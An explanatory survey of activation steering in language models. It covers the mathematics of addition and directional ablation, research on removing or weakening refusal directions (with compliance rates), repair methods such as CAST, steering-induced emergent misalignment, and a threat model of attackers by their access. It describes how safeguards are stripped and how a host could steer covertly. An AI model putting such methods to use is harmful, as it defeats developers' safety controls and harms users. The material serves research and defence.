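# Misuse of activation steering in running AI models, and how it differs from attacks on model weights

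## How activation steering changes a running model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It doesn't change the model's stored parameters, so the effect ends when the steering stops. Researchers developed it to study models and to adjust traits such as sentiment, honesty or flattery. It is also a security concern because it can make a model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse.

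### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred runs.

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they stay the same from one request to the next. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input, and the program needs them only while it processes that input. If the model were a spreadsheet, the weights would be the formulas and the activations would be the values in the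 cells. Steering overwrites some of those values partway through the calculation and leaves the formulas unchanged.

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. This running vector, one for each token, is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as a plain sum:

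h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a "communication channel" that does no processing itself but carries information between layers. They also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this. If someone inserts a vector partway through the model, later layers receive it in the same form as the output of earlier layers and compute from the altered sum.

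The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A concept need not correspond to any single entry. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries have no special significance. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across all the entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that many concepts correspond at least roughly to such directions. It has a good deal of experimental support but remains unproven, and some steering failures may come from cases where it does not hold.

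### How a model learns to refuse

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives it broad abilities but no dependable habit of refusing requests. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, more selective set of material.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations, some of which show a dangerous request followed by a refusal, and adjusts the weights to make such refusals more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe these two methods as the typical way to make a model both helpful and harmless, with refusal of harmful requests as a central part.

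After this kind of refusal training, a model produces refusals with the same weights and residual stream as everything else it writes, rather than with a separate component. Because these refusals depend on activations, anyone who can change the activations can interfere with them. Steering does not affect any separate filters a company may run on the model's input and output text.

### Adding a direction and removing one

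Most steering uses one of two operations on a residual stream vector x. The first is addition:

x' = x + αv

Here v is the steering vector, the direction in which someone wants to push the activations, and the number α sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

The second operation is directional ablation, which removes from x whatever part of it lies along a chosen direction r̂:

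x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The hat on r̂ means that the direction has length one. The dot product r̂ᵀx, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and subtracting that part leaves x with nothing along r̂.

In a toy example, the activation has two entries, x = (3, 1), and the steering direction is (1, 0). Addition with α = 2 gives (3, 1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 1). For ablation, the dot product of the direction and x is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, so ablation subtracts 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1). Both operations leave the second entry, which stands for everything else the model has computed, unchanged.

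It might seem that ablation is only subtraction with a well-chosen α. For a single activation that is true, but it fails as soon as the input varies:

| Activation x | Addition, α = 2 | Addition, α = −3 | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation removes each activation's component along the direction, so an activation with no such component is unchanged. Subtracting a constant that suits the first row removes too much in the other two.

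The direction (1, 0) keeps the arithmetic easy because it lines up with the first entry. Directions in a real model do not line up with a single entry, but the same formulas apply. For example, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one, the dot product with (3, 1) is 2.6, and ablation changes both entries, leaving (1.44, −1.08). The result has no part along r̂, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

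Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in the activation space of each of 13 openly available chat models. Removing this direction made a model refuse less, and adding it made a model refuse more. When they added it to one model, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

### Where the directions come from

The most common way to find a steering direction is to collect two sets of text that differ in the trait of interest, run the model on both, record the activations, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. Suppose two friendly sentences give the toy activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two hostile ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and their difference is (2, 0). Scaling this to length one gives the direction (1, 0) used above. The second entry varied from sentence to sentence,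 but it varied in the same way in both sets, so it cancelled out. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) still describes this method as "the standard recipe".

The cancelling works better the more closely the two sets match in every other respect. If one set were also longer or more formal, the difference would include length or formality too. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, with one letter for the behaviour they wanted and the other for its opposite. A related approach trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to tell the two sets apart, and takes the probe's weights as the direction.

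Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to choose the concept in advance. It is a second network, trained on a large number of activations from the first. It learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few features, drawn from a list much longer than the activation vector, and to rebuild the activation from that description. Limiting the number of features it can use at a time encourages each one to stand for one recognisable thing. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) explain the motive in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. A model appears to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and are hard to read off directly.

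Each feature has a direction, which is the vector that the autoencoder adds when it rebuilds an activation containing that feature. This vector can serve directly as v in the addition formula. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted such features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic, which built the model, lists features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium and function calls in computer code. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Researchers label features after extracting them, by looking at the text on which each one is active. These labels are useful descriptions, but they do not show every effect of adding a feature. Korznikov and colleagues report that adding some features with innocent labels also weakens refusals.

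### How the method developed, and how well it works

Researchers were steering activations before the technique had its present name. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) cite a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations as it wrote, and 2022 work that searched for a steering vector by repeated optimisation, once for each target sentence. Their own method, Activation Addition, published in August 2023, replaced the search with one subtraction. They ran the model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added it while the model continued another text. After the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues described a broader programme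 for reading and controlling concepts inside models in *Representation Engineering*. Their list of operations included both formulas given above, under the names "linear combination" and "projection". In December, Panickssery and colleagues released a preprint on contrastive activation addition, which replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds to reduce the noise in the vector. Many later papers, such as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), cite the 2024 conference version.

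One example in that work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. A user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, replies that this is a great idea when the sycophancy vector is added, and that desserts are not a healthy diet when the vector is subtracted.

Steering is less dependable than examples like these suggest. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested contrastive activation addition on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size between inputs and was unreliable for many behaviours. It worked better when the differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun argues that steering can be unreliable because a single direction sometimes poorly approximates how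 the model represents a behaviour. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger steering brings out more of the target trait but makes the text less coherent and usable. They suggest that a large push moves activations outside the region that later layers can handle. Wehner and colleagues surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded, more favourably, that steering tends to leave general abilities largely intact, though they too say reliability needs to improve. The trade-off between strength and coherence matters for misuse because stopping a model from refusing is of little use if it then writes nonsense.

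### Access and the threat

Steering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, whereas the more familiar methods, prompting and fine-tuning, change its input and its weights respectively. Anyone who can type can prompt a model. Fine-tuning lasts because its changes remain in any copy of the saved weights, while someone using steering must apply it again for each new input. However, some steering operations are exactly equivalent to editing the weights.

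Because steering changes the computation itself, it ordinarily requires white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internals as well as send it text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) specifies that this access is needed at every generation step. Customers using a chat website normally don't have it, but someone running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, has full access.

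Steering is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A researcher studying how refusal works and a person seeking answers the model would withhold can both subtract the same refusal direction. Security researchers describe the harmful case with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want to achieve. In the threat model for activation steering, someone who can reach a running model's activations changes them to obtain harmful output. In the simplest case, the attacker is the only user of the steered model, and the weights that everyone else downloads stay as the developer published them.

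## How much steering weakens a model's refusals

Steering can weaken refusals whether or not anyone intends it to. Some people remove refusals deliberately, usually by ablating the refusal direction. Researchers have also pushed activations in random directions to test how robust refusals are. Developers who steer for a harmless purpose, such as tidier output, can weaken refusals by accident. Deliberate removal usually has the largest effect, but accidental weakening is sometimes large too.

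Most studies report a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with harmful content. Many papers call it the attack success rate. The rate depends on the requests, the model and the judge that scores the answers, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Removing refusals on purpose

The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. Arditi and colleagues gave each of 13 chat models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models refused nearly all of them without steering, but refused far fewer and wrote harmful answers when the researchers ablated the refusal direction. For example, Llama 3 8B declined to write a defamatory article about a US president, then wrote one under ablation. When the researchers added the direction on 100 harmless requests, the models began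 refusing those.

A phrase search counted an answer as a refusal if it contained wording such as "I'm sorry". This measure alone would have been misleading, because gibberish without such wording would not count as a refusal. A second model, Llama Guard 2, therefore classified each answer as harmful or not.

The results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They present their work as proof that such a direction exists, not as the best way to find it.

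They also compared ablation with other attacks on a separate set of 159 harmful requests. For this they used a version of ablation built into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to the version applied at run time. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message:

| Model | Ablation with the default system prompt | Ablation without it | Prompt attack tailored to each request |
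|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

With the default system prompt, ablation worked less well on Llama 2 than tailoring a prompt to each request. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen. People who run a model on their own computer control the system prompt, so the results without it are more relevant to them.

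The ablated models kept most of their abilities. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

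Adding certain strings of apparently meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request makes a model comply. In an experiment on Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, but it suggests that a prompt attack can sometimes indirectly suppress the same direction that ablation removes.

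### Models that reason before answering

Whether an ordinary chat model refuses or complies is settled in the first words of its reply. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and the outcome can be settled at any point in that reasoning. It was therefore not obvious that ablation would have the same effect on reasoning models.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights. They first tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated up to five chains and up to five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers from the same chain varied less than answers from different chains, so the request alone did not determine the outcome.

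For some requests, a model refused or answered depending on its chain of thought, and the models differed in how early the chain determined the outcome. In one 8-billion-weight model, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the opening sentence of the chain often decided whether the model refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually.

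The researchers then ablated two versions of the refusal direction. They scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that considers whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. Scores below 0.4 counted as refusals. The larger test used 487 requests, some of them borderline, which is why the models did not refuse everything to begin with. The smaller one used 24 requests that all four models normally refused. Where the two versions of the direction gave different results, the table shows both ends of the range:

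| Model | Refusals before ablation, 487 requests | Refusals after ablation, 487 requests | Average score after ablation, 24 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4–10.1% | 0.29–0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9–4.1% | 0.71–0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5–8.5% | 0.50–0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5–7.0% | 0.52–0.56 |

Ablation removed most refusals, but the answers to requests that the models had always refused were often incomplete or only partly useful. GPT-OSS-20B had the most trouble. With one version of the direction, it failed to finish about 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 requests, and some turned into loops or gibberish. When it finished, it usually scored highly.

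Ablation also made the models worse at harmless work. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning tasks. The ablated model did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5–30% in relative terms. A 30% drop would take a model from 50 problems solved out of 100 to 35. The loss is much larger than the one Arditi and colleagues measured in ordinary chat models, but they used different benchmarks, and neither study tested both kinds of model.

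### Steering in random directions

A random direction has no intended meaning. If adding one to a model's activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, then a disturbance can weaken refusal even if it isn't designed to.

In the February 2026 version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues report that random steering raised harmful compliance from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. They tested models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon H1 families. In the main test, they tried 1,000 random directions on all 100 JailbreakBench requests. Averaged over all pairings, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud and deception.

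These rates are low, but the models otherwise worked almost normally. At the strength used in the main test, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell by less than 1%. Of the 1,000 directions, 387 made Llama comply with at least five requests each.

Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged the answers, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive ones as safe even if they mentioned something harmful. People reviewed 100 answers it had labelled harmful and agreed with the label on 94. They did not check answers labelled safe, so their review doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed. Korznikov and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound for that reason.

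They then repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and the average rate was again 4.6%. On a single request tested under identical conditions, the features produced rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions did. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful request. The paper's text gives 353 as the number that did so for at least five requests, but a figure caption gives 668.

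The features' labels did not show which ones would weaken refusals. Some of the most effective had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", and one of these also worked on a public steering service. A feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had previously refused.

No feature succeeded on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked in one category of harm was usually not much more likely than average to work in another. A company therefore couldn't show that a feature was safe by testing it on a few harmful requests, even if the model refused them all. Korznikov and colleagues also found that combining directions could produce a single direction that weakened refusals across a much wider range of requests.

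### Steering for a harmless purpose

Steering with random directions shows how fragile refusal is, but developers have little reason to do it. Two other 2026 studies tested vectors that a developer or researcher might choose.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used contrastive activation addition, which compares matched pairs of answers, to build vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They applied these vectors to six models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness produced the largest reported increase from steering alone, raising its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42%. Adding a simple prompt attack raised the rate to 80%.

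Most effects were much smaller. Steering alone typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and the average change for that same 14-billion-weight model, across all vectors and strengths, was 3.3 points. Changes of more than 30 points were common only when the researchers combined certain vectors with a prompt attack. Some vectors made the models refuse more. For instance, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems unexpectedly reduced harmful compliance.

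In the threat model of *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), a developer adds a steering vector to improve a product and then offers the steered model to the public. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type prompts and cannot see or change the steering.

They tested steering for two harmless aims on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B: reducing unnecessary refusals and producing valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Both kinds of steering worked. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

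Both kinds of steering also made the models less safe on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. With no prompt attack, steering against unnecessary refusals raised Llama 3's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%. This is partly expected, since the vector was meant to make the model refuse less, although it came only from harmless instructions. Steering toward JSON output raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%. This is a better test of an accidental effect, because a text format has no obvious connection with safety.

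Prompt attacks worked better on the steered models. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded on 77% of requests against ordinary Llama 2, 88.75% with JSON steering, and 95% with steering against unnecessary refusals. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests. JSON steering raised the success rate of one of them from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

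The abstract of *Steering Externalities* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, extends the claim to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning. The earlier version recommends that developers test the model with steering on, and again whenever they change the vector or its strength, since safety results for the unsteered model may no longer hold.

### Why harmless vectors affect refusal

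One explanation is that harmless vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Researchers measure overlap with cosine similarity:

cos(v, r̂) = r̂ᵀv / |v|

Here v is the steering vector, r̂ is the refusal direction and |v| is the length of v. The result is 1 if v and r̂ point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways and 0 if they are at right angles.

As a toy example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a developer builds the vector v = (−0.6, 0.8) to strengthen a harmless trait, represented by the second entry. The cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction is −0.6. If a harmful request produces the activation (3, 1), adding 2v gives (1.8, 2.6). This raises the second entry from 1 to 2.6, as the developer wanted, but it also lowers the component along the refusal direction from 3 to 1.8, so the model may no longer refuse.

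Li and colleagues tested this idea by fitting a straight line for each model:

change in compliance = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + error

The left side is the change in harmful compliance per unit of steering strength. A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing away from the refusal direction raise compliance and vectors pointing towards it lower it. The pattern was clearest under one of the two prompt attacks, where overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

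This was only a correlation, so they also removed the overlap and measured again:

v⊥ = v − r̂(r̂ᵀv)

This is directional ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. In the toy example, ablation leaves (0, 0.8), and adding twice that to (3, 1) gives (3, 2.6), with the refusal component intact. It helped much less in the real models, reducing steering's average effect on harmful compliance by roughly 15–25% in models larger than 3 billion weights and by about 11% in the smallest. Overlap with the refusal direction is therefore part of the cause, but removing it left most of the effect in place.

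Korznikov and colleagues argue that steering in many directions can weaken refusals, not only steering against the refusal direction. They compared the refusal direction with the 30 features that had weakened refusals most and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's activations, typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, positive or negative. The features therefore overlapped with the refusal direction hardly more than chance would predict. If they had all worked by suppressing one shared direction, a feature that succeeded on one request should also have succeeded on many others, and most did not. They conclude that steering disrupts the nonlinear computation that leads to a refusal.

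These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues' trait vectors sometimes overlapped substantially with the refusal direction, while Korznikov and colleagues' features did not. Refusal may also depend on several directions, so a vector that doesn't overlap with the one researchers measured could still interfere with another. Li and colleagues offer this as one reason their correction was incomplete, and add that later layers may recreate some of what it removed. Yamaguchi and colleagues found evidence for several directions in reasoning models, where the two versions of the refusal direction generally had low similarity to each other.

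Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the answer. A small change there can have a large effect, because a model that begins with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" tends to continue in the same way. This fits either explanation, since both overlap and general disruption could change the opening words.

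In a plot of the activations for harmful and harmless requests, steering also moved about 60% of the harmful ones into the harmless region. This evidence is weaker because the plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, which can distort the distances between points.

### Repairing a steering vector

If only part of a steering vector weakens refusals, a developer might be able to remove that part and keep the rest. The simplest method is to remove the vector's overlap with the known refusal direction, but most of the weakening remains. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead search for the part of the vector that weakens refusals.

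Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), learns a direction to remove from the vector. It looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, subject to two limits:

minimise L(safety), subject to L(effect) ≤ ε₁ and L(false refusal) ≤ ε₂

L(safety) measures how much less likely the steered model is than the original to use refusal words when responding to harmful requests. L(effect) measures how far the repaired vector departs from the original vector's intended effect. L(false refusal) measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ are the largest values of L(effect) and L(false refusal) that the developer will accept.

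Li and Kasneci tested the method on three models, with vectors for three traits and a range of prompt attacks, including some that the method had not encountered during training. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate, with the worst case in brackets:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
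| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| CAST | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Both repaired Qwen models complied less on average than they had without steering. This was possible because the safety measure rewards refusal beyond the original level. Llama's compliance rate ended slightly above its rate without steering, but far below its rate with the original vector.

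Li and Kasneci say their method does minimal harm to the vector's intended effect and to the model's handling of harmless requests. A smaller ε₁ keeps the vector closer to its original effect but recovers less safety, and they chose the value by experiment. The search is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

Xiong and colleagues tried a simpler fix, including harmful requests in the data used to build the vector. They report that this made the steered models more resistant to attack and preserved the benefits of steering, but they call the work preliminary.

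Such repairs help developers who want to keep a model's refusals. They don't protect against someone who controls the model and wants to remove its refusals, because that person can use an unrepaired vector.

### Harm across unrelated topics

Emergent misalignment is a related problem that researchers first found in fine-tuning. Training a model on harmful examples from one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering can have the same effect without changing the steered model's weights.

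The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, which gave almost no harmful answers before steering. Steering with a vector derived from one narrow task raised the rate in all 16 categories tested, including disinformation, malware and financial advice. An answer counted only if an automated judge found it both harmful and coherent. Overall, the steered model gave more such answers than a model fine-tuned on the same task, although the fine-tuned model gave more in some categories. The steered model's harmful answers also contained fewer stray references to computer code than the fine-tuned model's, which would make them more useful to someone trying to cause harm.

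Stronger steering raised the rate of harmful answers up to a point, after which the text began to become incoherent and the rate fell. The effect also appeared in other model families, but its size varied considerably.

This breadth contrasts with the narrow effects that Korznikov and colleagues found for individual features. The vectors had different origins, and Cao and colleagues suggest that limited test conditions explain why earlier studies seemed to disagree. Their main tests used harmful requests, so the results mostly measure how readily the model complies across many topics. They are weaker evidence of whether a steered model would volunteer something harmful in response to an innocent question.

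### Model size, judges and real harm

The largest model in these studies had 72 billion weights, and many of the detailed results come from models with 7 or 8 billion. None of the studies steered a leading commercial model. The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In Li and colleagues' tests of the Qwen family, prompt attacks combined with steering generally had larger effects on bigger models, but steering alone did not. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation worked less well on larger Llama 2 models when the system prompt was present, but without the prompt its success rate stayed above 60% at every size.

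Automated judges scored nearly all the answers, and they applied different standards. Llama Guard 2 labels an answer safe or unsafe. The HarmBench judge that Xiong and colleagues used checks whether the answer is harmful and relevant to the request. StrongREJECT gives partial credit for detail. A vague but willing answer could therefore count as a success in one study and score low in another.

These scores do not show whether an answer would help someone do harm. A judge can mark an answer as harmful because it looks like dangerous instructions, even if the instructions would not work. Many of the test requests also require no special knowledge. JailbreakBench, for example, includes requests for fake customer reviews and for a message encouraging someone to gamble away their savings, which most people could write unaided. For a technically difficult request, whether the answer helps depends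 on the model's knowledge and reasoning, and ablation can damage its reasoning. The tests also score only written answers, so they do not measure what a steered model could do as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task.

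## Who has the access and skill to steer a model

In nearly all the experiments on weakened refusals, researchers ran the models on machines they controlled. Other people have less control, and their level of control determines whether they can steer a model and whose conversations they could affect. The table compares four possible attackers.

| Attacker | What they can read | What they can change | Whose requests they affect | What else the same access allows |
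|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone running a downloaded open-weight model | Weights, activations and all text | Weights, activations, system prompt and any filter | Their own | Fine-tuning, lasting edits to the weights, prompt attacks |
| An insider, host or intruder who controls the serving software | Users' conversations and activations, and often the weights | Activations, system prompt, filters and the choice of model | Any or all users of the service | Recording conversations, rewriting replies, copying or replacing the model |
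| A customer of a steering service | Replies and feature labels, and on some research services activations | Activations, within the limits of the interface | Their own, and those of anyone using a product they build on the service | Prompt attacks |
| An ordinary user | Replies | The text they send | Their own | Prompt attacks |

### Running a downloaded model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the program that runs it, so they can steer it however they like. The developer can't see their requests or stop them. The steering affects only their own copy, though they can put that copy online for others to use.

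The same person has other ways to get around a refusal. They can delete the system prompt, write the first words of the model's reply so that it continues from there, fine-tune the model, or use automated tools that remove refusals from the weights. Steering may therefore add little risk from this attacker. Fine-tuning can also add new knowledge, while steering draws only on what the model has already learned. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying and steering models, advises developers to fine-tune when they want to add new knowledge in its 2024 post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*.

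The main obstacle is hardware. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up 810 gigabytes and needs several data-centre processors. Well-equipped organisations can steer even larger models. Goodfire recorded 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, and used them to steer the model midway through its chain of thought.

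### Controlling the software that serves a model

Most people use models that run on someone else's servers. The host that runs the service, an insider who works for the host and can change its software, and an intruder who has broken in can all steer other people's conversations.

In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2024) describe an attacker who takes an open-weight model such as Llama 2, adds harmful steering and hosts the result for the public through a website or an API. The model then responds to ordinary questions with the behaviour the attacker chose. Wang and Shu considered attacks on the model's refusals as well as attacks that make its answers less truthful, more toxic or more biased. Users are the victims when the attacker aims to spread false or biased answers.

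Wang and Shu argue that steering is easier to conceal than a prompt attack, because the attacker doesn't have to hide an altered prompt from the user. The advantage seems modest, since a host can also hide a system prompt. They also assume that the attacker can't afford to fine-tune the model, which is less convincing now that cheap fine-tuning methods are common.

If a company keeps a commercial model's weights private, the possible attackers are its staff, any partner that hosts the model, and intruders. Such a model can be steered while the public is using it, as Anthropic did openly in a demo called "Golden Gate Claude". Neuronpedia is a public website for studying models, and its guide, *Steering*, uses that demo to explain what the site's own tool does.

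Software can also apply steering only in certain situations. Goodfire gave the example of a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry. An insider could use a similar condition to steer the model only for certain users or topics, which would make the steering harder to notice.

Someone with this much control often has simpler options, such as rewriting replies or changing the system prompt. Steering might still appeal because it leaves few traces. Copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes out of the company. A steering vector with 4,096 entries takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, and using it leaves the stored weights unchanged.

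This attacker is very different from a customer using a company's interface. The threat model in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers "a compromised or researcher-controlled inference pipeline" and excludes a remote user of a protected service. An inference pipeline is the software that turns a request into a reply. The paper notes that standard interfaces to closed models don't let customers change internal states. Its experiments and Wang and Shu's both used open-weight models. The results are evidence of what an attacker could do after gaining control of a server, but not of how hard it is to gain that control.

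### Using a service that offers steering

Some services let their users steer models. Goodfire's Ember hosted two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers chose from a list of labelled features and set how strongly to apply each one. Neuronpedia offers a similar choice and lets signed-in users supply their own vectors.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives much broader access. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can inspect and modify the internal calculations of open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, without hosting a copy. The conference paper *NNsight and NDIF* explains that a researcher specifies an experiment with the NNsight software package, and NDIF runs it on shared hardware. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* calls this structured access, because users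 can probe and customise a large model "without taking custody of the weights".

A customer's steering normally affects only their own requests, but if they build a product on the service, it also affects the product's users. Xiong and colleagues studied this situation and found that a developer's steering for a harmless purpose made prompt attacks by users more successful.

These services host open-weight models, which customers could usually download themselves. The services supply hardware and convenience, which matter more for a model that fills 810 gigabytes than for one that fills 16. Letting the public freely steer a closed model would be a bigger step, because outsiders have no other way to reach its activations.

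### Whether steering needs white-box access

The program that runs a model needs white-box access to steer it, because it has to overwrite activations during the calculation. The person who chooses the new values doesn't always need that access, although researchers often say that steering requires it.

Goodfire's customers could change a model's activations without holding its weights. Korznikov and colleagues describe one of their own attacks, which uses a single direction built by combining others, as needing only "black-box" access. To build that direction, an attacker must be able to steer the model and read its replies, but doesn't need its weights, its token probabilities or its gradients, which are calculations of how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect its output. However, "black-box" usually describes someone who can only send text, and that person couldn't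 carry out this attack. Steering requires a way to change activations, either directly or through a service.

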